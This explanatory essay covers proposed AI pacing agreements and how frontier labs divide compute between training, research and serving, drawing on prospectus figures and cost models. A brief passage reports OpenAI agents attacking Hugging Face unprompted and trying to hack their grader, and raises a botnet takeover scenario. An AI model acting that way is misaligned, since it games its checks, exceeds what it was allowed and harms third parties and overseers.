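# Training costs, deployment costs and competitive gaps under AI pacing agreements

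## What is a pacing agreement, and what does AI compute get used for?

A pacing agreement is a voluntary, legal or international arrangement that limits how fast the most capable AI models improve, without necessarily stopping it. It concerns the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at the "frontier", the highest level of capability anyone has reached. These companies use their computer chips both to develop new models and to run finished ones for paying customers. Most pacing proposals restrict development but let companies keep selling their existing models.

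The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) popularized the word "pacing". In it, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. The letter's page lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter doesn't define pacing or propose a speed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow development later, not for a stop or a pause. Danny Sawyer, a signatory from Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

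Later definitions differ on whether pacing can include a pause. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pacing means moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified capability level. A complete temporary pause qualifies because it affects that timing, and the group lists one as its simplest option. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He says companies should take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the same position, saying he wants progress to be slower than it could be but still fast, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a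 IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers the term vague and prefers a conditional version, in which government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving and applying existing models. Under this approach, development might still be much faster than it is today.

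A pause stops improvement for a time. An open letter of March 2023 asked for six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The campaign group PauseAI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. A ban lasts longer and can restrict more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. Companies would have to stop serving frontier models to customers under a Halt, whereas the pause that the AI Futures Project sketches would let them use their chips to serve outside customers but for nothing else, so any remaining chips would stand idle.

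Amodei gives two reasons for pacing. He argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because models increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and that this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two would be worth having now because researchers can learn about dangerous behaviour by studying today's models. The 2023 call for a pause made little sense to him because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

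The evidence for the speed-up is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while the research institute Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Later in the autumn, the evaluation nonprofit METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's estimate supports Amodei, but it covers only one company and one kind of task.

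Opposition comes from several directions. President Trump, who sees AI as a winner-take-all race, called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of the essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some sceptics suspect leading companies of seeking rules that suit them, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, adds that outsiders cannot verify a delay when only the company knew the original date. Slowing down would also mean forgoing some economic growth and medical cures, which IFP stresses even while recommending preparation.

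Other critics find pacing too weak. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate hard with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause that bound everyone, which leaves the main disagreement open.

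### The life of a model

In AI, "compute" means computing power, roughly the number of specialised chips multiplied by the hours they run. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train many small models with different data and designs, and keep what works. They also use existing models to write and filter training data. Most of this compute is used to learn how to do the expensive main training run, rather than to make a product.

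The next stage is pretraining, in which thousands of chips run in sync for weeks or months while the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, the software calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts that weight slightly. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but is not yet good at carrying out tasks.

Reinforcement learning supplies much of that skill. The model receives a problem, such as a bug to fix, and generates many attempts, which developers call rollouts. A grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts usually takes most of the chip time, because the model must produce them token by token, whereas the adjustment can process a whole attempt at once. Generating a rollout is much the same computation as answering a customer. The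 AI Futures Project worries that a company under a pacing rule could have an outside firm generate rollouts as an ordinary customer and send back the graded data.

After testing, the company releases the model and the weights stop changing. Serving, also called inference, means running copies of the model on groups of chips to answer outside users, and more users require more copies. The company's staff also use the model to write code, design experiments and produce data for the next model, so the AI Futures Project counts "running AIs" as part of research, along with training and experiments.

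The final training run, which produces the released model, thus uses only part of research compute, so delaying only that run may achieve little. When Anthropic put off a pretraining run by six weeks in November 2026, Lifland estimated that such a delay, with other research continuing, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. This estimate comes from a forecasting model rather than observation, and he thinks it is somewhat too low. Even so, the true figure would have to be at least 14 times higher for the capabilities to be delayed by the full six weeks.

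### What a company pays once, and what it pays per use

Experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning cost the same whether a thousand people or a billion later use the model, while the cost of serving it grows with every token. Internal use falls between the two. Its cost also grows with use, but it helps produce a better next model instead of bringing in revenue.

A standard approximation compares training and serving by the number of arithmetic operations each requires. Running one token through a model that uses *N* weights per token takes about 2*N* operations. Learning from one token takes about 6*N*, because the software must also work backwards through the calculation to find how to correct the weights. Pretraining on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations and serving *T* tokens takes about 2*NT*, so the two are equal when *T* = 3*D*, whatever the size of the model.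 For example, serving 60 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as pretraining on 20 trillion. Including experiments and reinforcement learning in the training total would raise the number of served tokens needed to match it. Measured in chip hours, serving matches pretraining sooner than the formula implies, because chips usually do fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train.

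One-off development costs favour the company with the most customers. A hypothetical model might cost $2 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to serve. If it serves 1,000 trillion tokens over its life, development adds $2 per million tokens, for a full cost of $3. A rival with the same costs but a quarter of the traffic must recover $8 per million tokens for development, for a full cost of $9. Development costs do recur, however, because frontier companies start on the next model immediately. Pacing lengthens the time between these costs while income from serving continues.

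The same chip can usually do either job, since training and serving both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. But pretraining needs many chips close together, connected by very fast networks, while serving can be spread across smaller sites and depends heavily on how quickly a chip reads its memory. Some chips suit only serving, so moving capacity from training to serving is easier than the reverse. The switch is also hard to observe because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

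### Two ways to measure a lead

A leader is a developer at or near the best current capability, and a follower reaches the same level months later. Both terms can also apply to countries. The compute gap is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's. Astral Codex Ten's starting estimate is that the United States has ten times as much as China. The capability gap is the distance between their models, and it looks much smaller. According to WSOC-TV, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If both estimates are roughly right, a tenfold compute advantage currently corresponds to a capability lead of usually a year at most.

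A capability gap can be expressed in months or in points on an index, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. The gap can widen on one measure while it narrows on the other.

Suppose a leader, Alder, has been gaining 2 points a month and stands at 160. A follower, Birch, stands at 148, a level Alder passed six months ago. An agreement then slows Alder to half a point a month. Birch has fewer new ideas and model outputs to borrow, so it gains only 1 point a month.

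| Months after the slowdown | Alder | Birch | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 148 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 163 | 154 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 166 | 160 | 6 | 12 |
| 18 | 169 | 166 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 172 | 172 | 0 | 0 |

Over the first year, the gap halves in points but doubles in months. The gap in points shrinks whenever the follower is improving faster than the leader is now, while the gap in months grows whenever the follower is improving more slowly than the leader did at the same level. Both happen while Birch's speed is between Alder's present speed of 0.5 points a month and its past speed of 2. After month 12, Birch reaches the levels that Alder passed through slowly, and the gap in months falls sharply too. Because a lag in months depends partly on how fast the leader used to improve, it can remain large for some time after the lead in points has begun to shrink.

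A customer choosing between two products today cares about something closer to the gap in points, although a point may not be worth the same everywhere on the scale. A government deciding how long its companies can safely wait needs another number, the time a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. If Alder stopped at 160, Birch would need twelve months to catch up at its reduced speed, although it began only six months behind. Similarly, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms.

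It is therefore hard to say who gains if such an agreement slows training but not serving. Alder still has the better product and more customers to spread its costs over, and it can use its training chips to serve them. Birch has less to copy, but Alder is also improving more slowly, and Birch's own training may not be limited.

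## How much do developers spend on training and how much on serving?

Few AI developers publish how they divide their compute, and most available figures come from documents prepared for investors. Research and training take about half of the compute budget or more at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders with usable figures, and about 80% and 95% at two smaller followers. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

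### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its computing costs include fees to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*). Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

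| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Reported |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Reported, as "cost of revenue" |
| Serving free users | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Estimated |

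The last two rows are estimates because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware seems to have taken its ceiling on the cost of serving free users from the sales and marketing budget. For early 2025 the ceiling is $119 million, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the whole budget at $120 million. The research figure is the total minus both kinds of serving. It is a minimum because free users may have cost less than the ceiling and cost of revenue may include things other than compute.

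Research, training and internal use therefore took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with at least 51% a year earlier. Serving costs more than doubled over that year, but estimated research spending grew almost fivefold.

Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it would presumably have served more with more chips. The low share for serving partly reflects a decision to keep most of the scarce supply for research.

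*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter figures. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought about half of this, $5.0 billion, under short-term commitments. Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so its spending probably grew faster than its computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the interim accounts are unaudited.

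Anthropic's quarterly expenses also depend heavily on forecasts made a year or more earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, the company buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense when the capacity becomes available, regardless of demand. By November its commitments had reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it expects to incur about half of that before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips.

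The prospectus replaces several press estimates, which were close on total compute spending. For 2025, Epoch AI had relied on reports in *The Information* that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after serving costs. Those figures implied $2.7 billion for serving and $6.8 billion in all. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave $7.3 billion for computing that year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For 2026, press reports put compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, while the company's figures imply about $3.4 billion and $5.6 billion. The earlier estimates also put research at 60% of compute spending in 2025, which is compatible with the minimum of 51% for the first half of that year.

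### OpenAI's changing split

The figures for OpenAI are less certain. In September 2024 journalists saw documents that the company had shared with investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute that year, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, in which case OpenAI would have used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives about $5 billion for research and development, or 74% of all compute spending. The assumption makes little difference to this share, which would be 69% with no spreading and 77% with spreading over three years.

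Epoch cautions that the documents may not be completely reliable because they included projections for the last quarter of 2024, but it did check them against other evidence. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion, so spending $1.8 billion on serving would have left a plausible margin of about 50%.

By 2025 the split between research and serving was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which again relies on reported figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. An even split would be about $8 billion each. On these figures, spending on serving more than quadrupled in a year, while research spending rose by about 60%.

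A later leak provides a loose check on the total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 showed costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The account is second-hand, based on reporting by the writer Ed Zitron that the *Financial Times* verified. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute, and OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, so the match with $16 billion could be partly a coincidence.

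OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch gives no split for this sum. If the split remained even, research would receive about $25 billion, which is five times the 2024 amount but a smaller share of the budget than in 2024.

Serving's share has moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't necessarily rise as a company grows. One possible reason is that OpenAI serves around one billion people, whereas most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage.

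### The small share of final training runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took up 9.6% of the research budget at OpenAI, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

OpenAI spent about $480 million (9.6% of $5 billion) on final training runs in 2024, or 7% of its total compute spending that year, including serving. A limit on final runs alone would have applied directly to only that 7%.

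The research totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents for their share listings in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For most models they began with the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For example, a run of 10^25 operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

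None of these inputs is certain. Denain and Wu put the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and utilisation in pretraining at 15% to 35%, then ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to obtain a range of results. Developers pay for research months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the OpenAI estimate. Epoch estimated its cost more directly, from the number of chips and the length of the training run, because it had better evidence about these than about the number of operations. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, with the same range of hourly prices. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's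 spending on research compute.

MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on the training cost of a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% may be slightly too high because its research total omits hardware the company owns.

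The figures for reinforcement learning are less certain. The study's main text assumes 5% to 20% utilisation at this stage, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%. Lower utilisation makes a run more expensive, so the choice of range affects the cost estimate for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

All three percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait to start the next job, whereas a final run keeps the chips busy. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending. The size of the difference is unknown, but final runs would have to use chips about ten times as efficiently as other research to account for half of OpenAI's computation.

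### How followers divide their spending

Serving takes a much smaller share of compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai than at the leaders. In the table, Anthropic's serving figures cover both paying and free users, and OpenAI's 2025 figures are the reported $16 billion divided in half.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
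| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

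The two followers have high research shares mostly because they sold so little. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in its nine months, and Z.ai had $27 million in its six. Development costs don't fall when traffic is low, so a company with few customers will spend most of its compute budget on research even if that budget is small.

The followers' figures come from published accounts, but they are not fully consistent. Epoch lists $142 million of research compute at MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for a full year that includes those months. Either the definitions differ slightly or one of the figures is wrong, but the effect on the share is probably small.

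Denain and Wu also expected followers to divide their research budgets differently from leaders. A company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, skip many experiments and put more of its money into final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

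### What blurs the line between research and serving

Comparisons between companies are unreliable because their serving costs may not treat free users the same way. Serving took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 if only paying customers are counted, and at most 34% if free users are included. OpenAI's reported serving costs probably include its free users, so the 34% is the better figure to compare with OpenAI's 50%.

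Internal use is harder to measure. Anthropic disclosed that its staff's use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The compute costs much less than those prices. Staff costs without stock-based pay were about $200 million a month in the third quarter, and serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half. If the same figures applied to internal use in April, the compute cost perhaps $30 million that month, or 3% of average monthly research spending.

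The cost of internal use could have been far higher by September. A 250-fold rise in eight months means roughly doubling every month. Steady growth at that rate would have brought the September cost to about $1 billion, nearly 30% of Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the third quarter. Growth probably wasn't that steady, so the calculation shows only that internal use could have become a major expense. Some internal use also has little to do with research, since sales and operations staff use Claude too.

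The compute that cloud partners use to run developers' models is a larger source of uncertainty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own marketplaces, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch presumes that a developer's compute figures leave out the chips its partners use to run its models. It estimates that including them would have raised the totals for both OpenAI and Anthropic by around 25% at the end of 2025, and gives 50% as an upper bound for OpenAI.

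Applying the 25% to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 would add about $2.2 billion of serving and lower the minimum research share from 66% to 53%. Adding 50% would lower it to 44%. The prospectus shows that most of Anthropic's own compute spending goes to research, but this doesn't establish that most of the chips running Claude are used for research.

When a business buys Claude through its cloud account, the cloud company keeps a fee, which Anthropic records under sales and marketing. Hindustan Times reports that fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion over the year, more than the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers. If part of this money in effect pays for chips that the partners run, the full cost of serving is higher than Anthropic's reported cost of revenue.

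### Why serving can dominate the industry but not a laboratory

The leading AI laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. So even if every one of them spent most of its compute on research, most of the world's total could still go to running models rather than developing them, as people sometimes claim.

Epoch estimates each laboratory's computing power from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The estimates for December 2025 cover research and serving together:

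| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch puts the chips in operation worldwide at about 16 million H100-equivalents if they are installed one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if installation takes two quarters. The five laboratories would then have used 38% or 51% of the total, respectively. The rest supports smaller language-model companies, freely downloadable models, image and video generation, and social media recommendation systems. Epoch has not attempted a full breakdown of these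 other uses, so its figures don't support a reliable worldwide split.

A made-up example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose the leading laboratories have 40% of the world's AI compute and use 60% of it for research, while everyone else uses only 20% of theirs for research. The laboratories' research then takes 24% of world compute, and research elsewhere takes 12%. Serving and other everyday uses take the remaining 64%, even though the leading laboratories use most of their own compute for research.

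How serving is divided between organizations can add to the difference. When a cloud partner runs a laboratory's model, the work counts as serving in the industry total but may be missing from the laboratory's accounts. At Google, about half of the compute for machine learning goes to the cloud division, which also serves DeepMind's Gemini model to businesses. An estimate for DeepMind therefore has to include part of the cloud division's compute.

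The word "inference" is also ambiguous, because it can mean running a model for any purpose or running it to serve users. Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning is inference in the first sense, but developers count its cost as research. A lab could therefore use most of its chips to run models, rather than to adjust their weights, and still spend most of its budget on research.

The worldwide split may come to resemble the laboratories' own if OpenAI and Anthropic continue to outgrow the industry. In an illustration by Epoch, the two companies start with 20% of world compute and their share grows by 33% a year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that this could continue unless chips and data centres were built much faster, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

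## Can computing power spent on serving replace computing power spent on training?

Computing power spent on serving can replace computing power spent on training to some extent. A company that is not allowed to train a stronger model can still get better answers from the one it has by letting it compute for longer on each question. The model might write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought"), or make many separate attempts from which a test program picks one that works. Extra training can also reduce the computing power needed for serving, since a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text can match a bigger one and costs less to run. How much capability a limit on training takes away therefore depends on how much extra serving computation is needed to make up for the lost training.

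### What the two kinds of computing cost

At about 6 operations per weight to learn from a token and 2 to generate one, the sums for a model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for any one token) and 10 trillion training tokens are:

training = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

generating one token = 2 × 10^11 operations

tokens served when the two are equal = 6 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 3 × 10^13, or 30 trillion

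At 1,000 tokens per answer, serving 30 billion answers uses as much computing power as training the model. If the model reasons ten times as long, 3 billion answers use that much.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts by comparing the computing OpenAI used to serve customers with the computing used in a training run. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, at a time when developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. By this comparison, a year of serving used about as much computing as one training run. Nothing obvious ties the number of customers to the length of a training run, but Epoch argues that a company that can swap one kind of computing for the other will save money by keeping them roughly equal.

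### Why the cheapest mix is roughly even

Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to serve it. If using ten times as much compute for training lets the company serve a model of the same quality with a tenth of the compute, it can use 10 units for each. Its total compute then falls from 101 units to 20.

The general version needs two quantities, *T* for training compute and *I* for the inference compute that a fixed number of answers requires. Assume that capability depends on *T*^*a* × *I*^*b*, where *a* and *b* measure how much each kind of compute helps. Raising *T* by 1% then allows *I* to fall by about *a*/*b* per cent at the same capability. The change costs 0.01*T* and saves 0.01 × (*a*/*b*) × *I*. At the cheapest mix these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise the company could save by moving a little further in one direction. So:

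*T* / *I* = *a* / *b*

If training compute is twice as effective as serving compute (*a* = 2*b*), the company should put two thirds of its compute into training. The cheapest split would be ten to one only if one kind of compute were ten times as effective as the other, and Epoch found no evidence of a difference that large.

When *a* = *b*, the company starts with 1 unit each of training and inference compute. If a cap cuts training to 0.1 units, inference must rise to 10 units to keep the same capability, and total compute rises from 2 units to 10.1, about five times as much. With a milder cap that halves training compute, inference compute must double, for a total of 2.5 units, or 25% more.

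This extra inference compute only preserves a given level of capability. If a company had been tripling both kinds of compute every year and an agreement froze its training compute, it would need to multiply inference compute by nine every year to improve at the old pace. This leaves out better algorithms, which would help in either case. Substitution might therefore make up for a short delay, but the inference compute required would multiply with each additional year.

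### How far the exchange stretches

The real exchange between serving compute and training compute has limits that the formula leaves out. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured how far several techniques could take this exchange before the rate became worse than 6 to 1.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Evidence from | Can it save training? |
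|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | Language models | No |
| Pruning (deleting unimportant weights) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | Image models | No |
| Searching through possible moves | 40-fold | 40-fold | The board game Hex | Yes |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | Code and mathematics | Yes |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | Code and mathematics | Yes |

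The last column matters most for a pacing agreement. The first two techniques spend extra training compute to save on serving, so they don't help a company whose training is capped. Making many attempts helps, but the enormous range in the bottom row applies only where a computer can check answers easily, such as by running automatic tests on a program. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute would cut training compute by about a factor of ten. They excluded tasks that need specific facts, since extra inference can't supply facts the model never learned. Combining techniques might cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the total saving is usually less than the product of the separate savings, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

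These measurements predate reasoning models, which developers train to use long chains of thought, and the report could not quantify the effect of chain of thought.

A company that knows it will face a cap can also prepare for it. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked what model a developer should train if it plans to sample many answers to each question. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance for a single attempt. Halving the size of the model roughly halves the computing power needed for each attempt, so the developer can make twice as many attempts with the same total. If a large model solves a problem 10% of the time and one half its size solves it 7% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts with the large model and 77% in twenty with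 the small one.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their equations to 106 small models and found that the best choice for a given training budget was a much smaller model, trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A company under a cap on training operations could follow this recipe without using any extra operations, and each attempt its model made at a task would use less computing power. However, the largest model they tested had only 901 million parameters, and the tasks were simple. Their success measure also counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, whereas a customer needs someone to pick out the correct answer.

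### Does the parity claim fit real budgets?

Company spending loosely fits Epoch AI's prediction that training and serving should receive roughly equal computing power, though the fit depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI's research compute cost nearly three times as much as its serving, while its final training runs cost about a quarter as much as serving. At Z.ai, research cost about twenty times as much as serving, well outside the tenfold band that Epoch considers plausible. Epoch's model assumes that developers know demand in advance, and a company with few customers probably did not choose its ratio of research to serving.

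Growth also distorts the comparison. Developers pay to develop a model before they pay to serve it, so a fast-growing company's current budget covers developing a large future model and serving a smaller present one. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If serving each model eventually cost as much as developing it, but six months later on average, research would take 67% of the budget at Anthropic and 63% at OpenAI. Anthropic's actual share was at least 66% in early 2026, and OpenAI's was about 50% in 2025. The six-month lag is a guess, so these figures support parity only weakly, but a research share well above half doesn't refute it.

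### Inference that ends up in the next model

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. At deployment, extra compute improves a single answer and must be spent again for the next one. It also limits how widely a company can offer the result, because if each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. During training, a developer uses the extra compute to produce better examples and trains a model on them, so the improvement stays in the model's weights.

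Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its neural network suggested good moves in a single pass, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to find better ones. After 25,000 games played this way, the developers trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days, the network without search had a rating of 3,055, about the level of the best human players. The computing used to play the games had produced a network that could play well with very little computing per move. Ord pointed out in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory do this successfully with language models, and that the process might stall early.

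Ordinary reinforcement learning already includes inference, because the model generates attempts and then learns from them. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations (2 out of every 8). If it keeps only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 77%. A cap that counted only the operations used to adjust weights would miss all of this generation. According to Ord, inference during training counts towards the training total under the EU's AI Act, although the duties begin only when the company puts the model on the European market.

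Counting generation is difficult for a different reason, because the inspector has to know what happened to the text afterwards. An exchange with a customer is serving if the company discards it, but the same operations arguably belong to training if the company keeps the exchange, grades it and trains on it. An inspector can't determine which it will be by observing the chips' work at the time.

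Reinforcement learning also determines how much a model gains from thinking longer. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that it added only about 1% to the training costs of the first reasoning models, but it taught them to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Most of the improvement came from these longer chains. An agreement that exempted small training runs could therefore permit the reinforcement learning that makes inference a good substitute for training.

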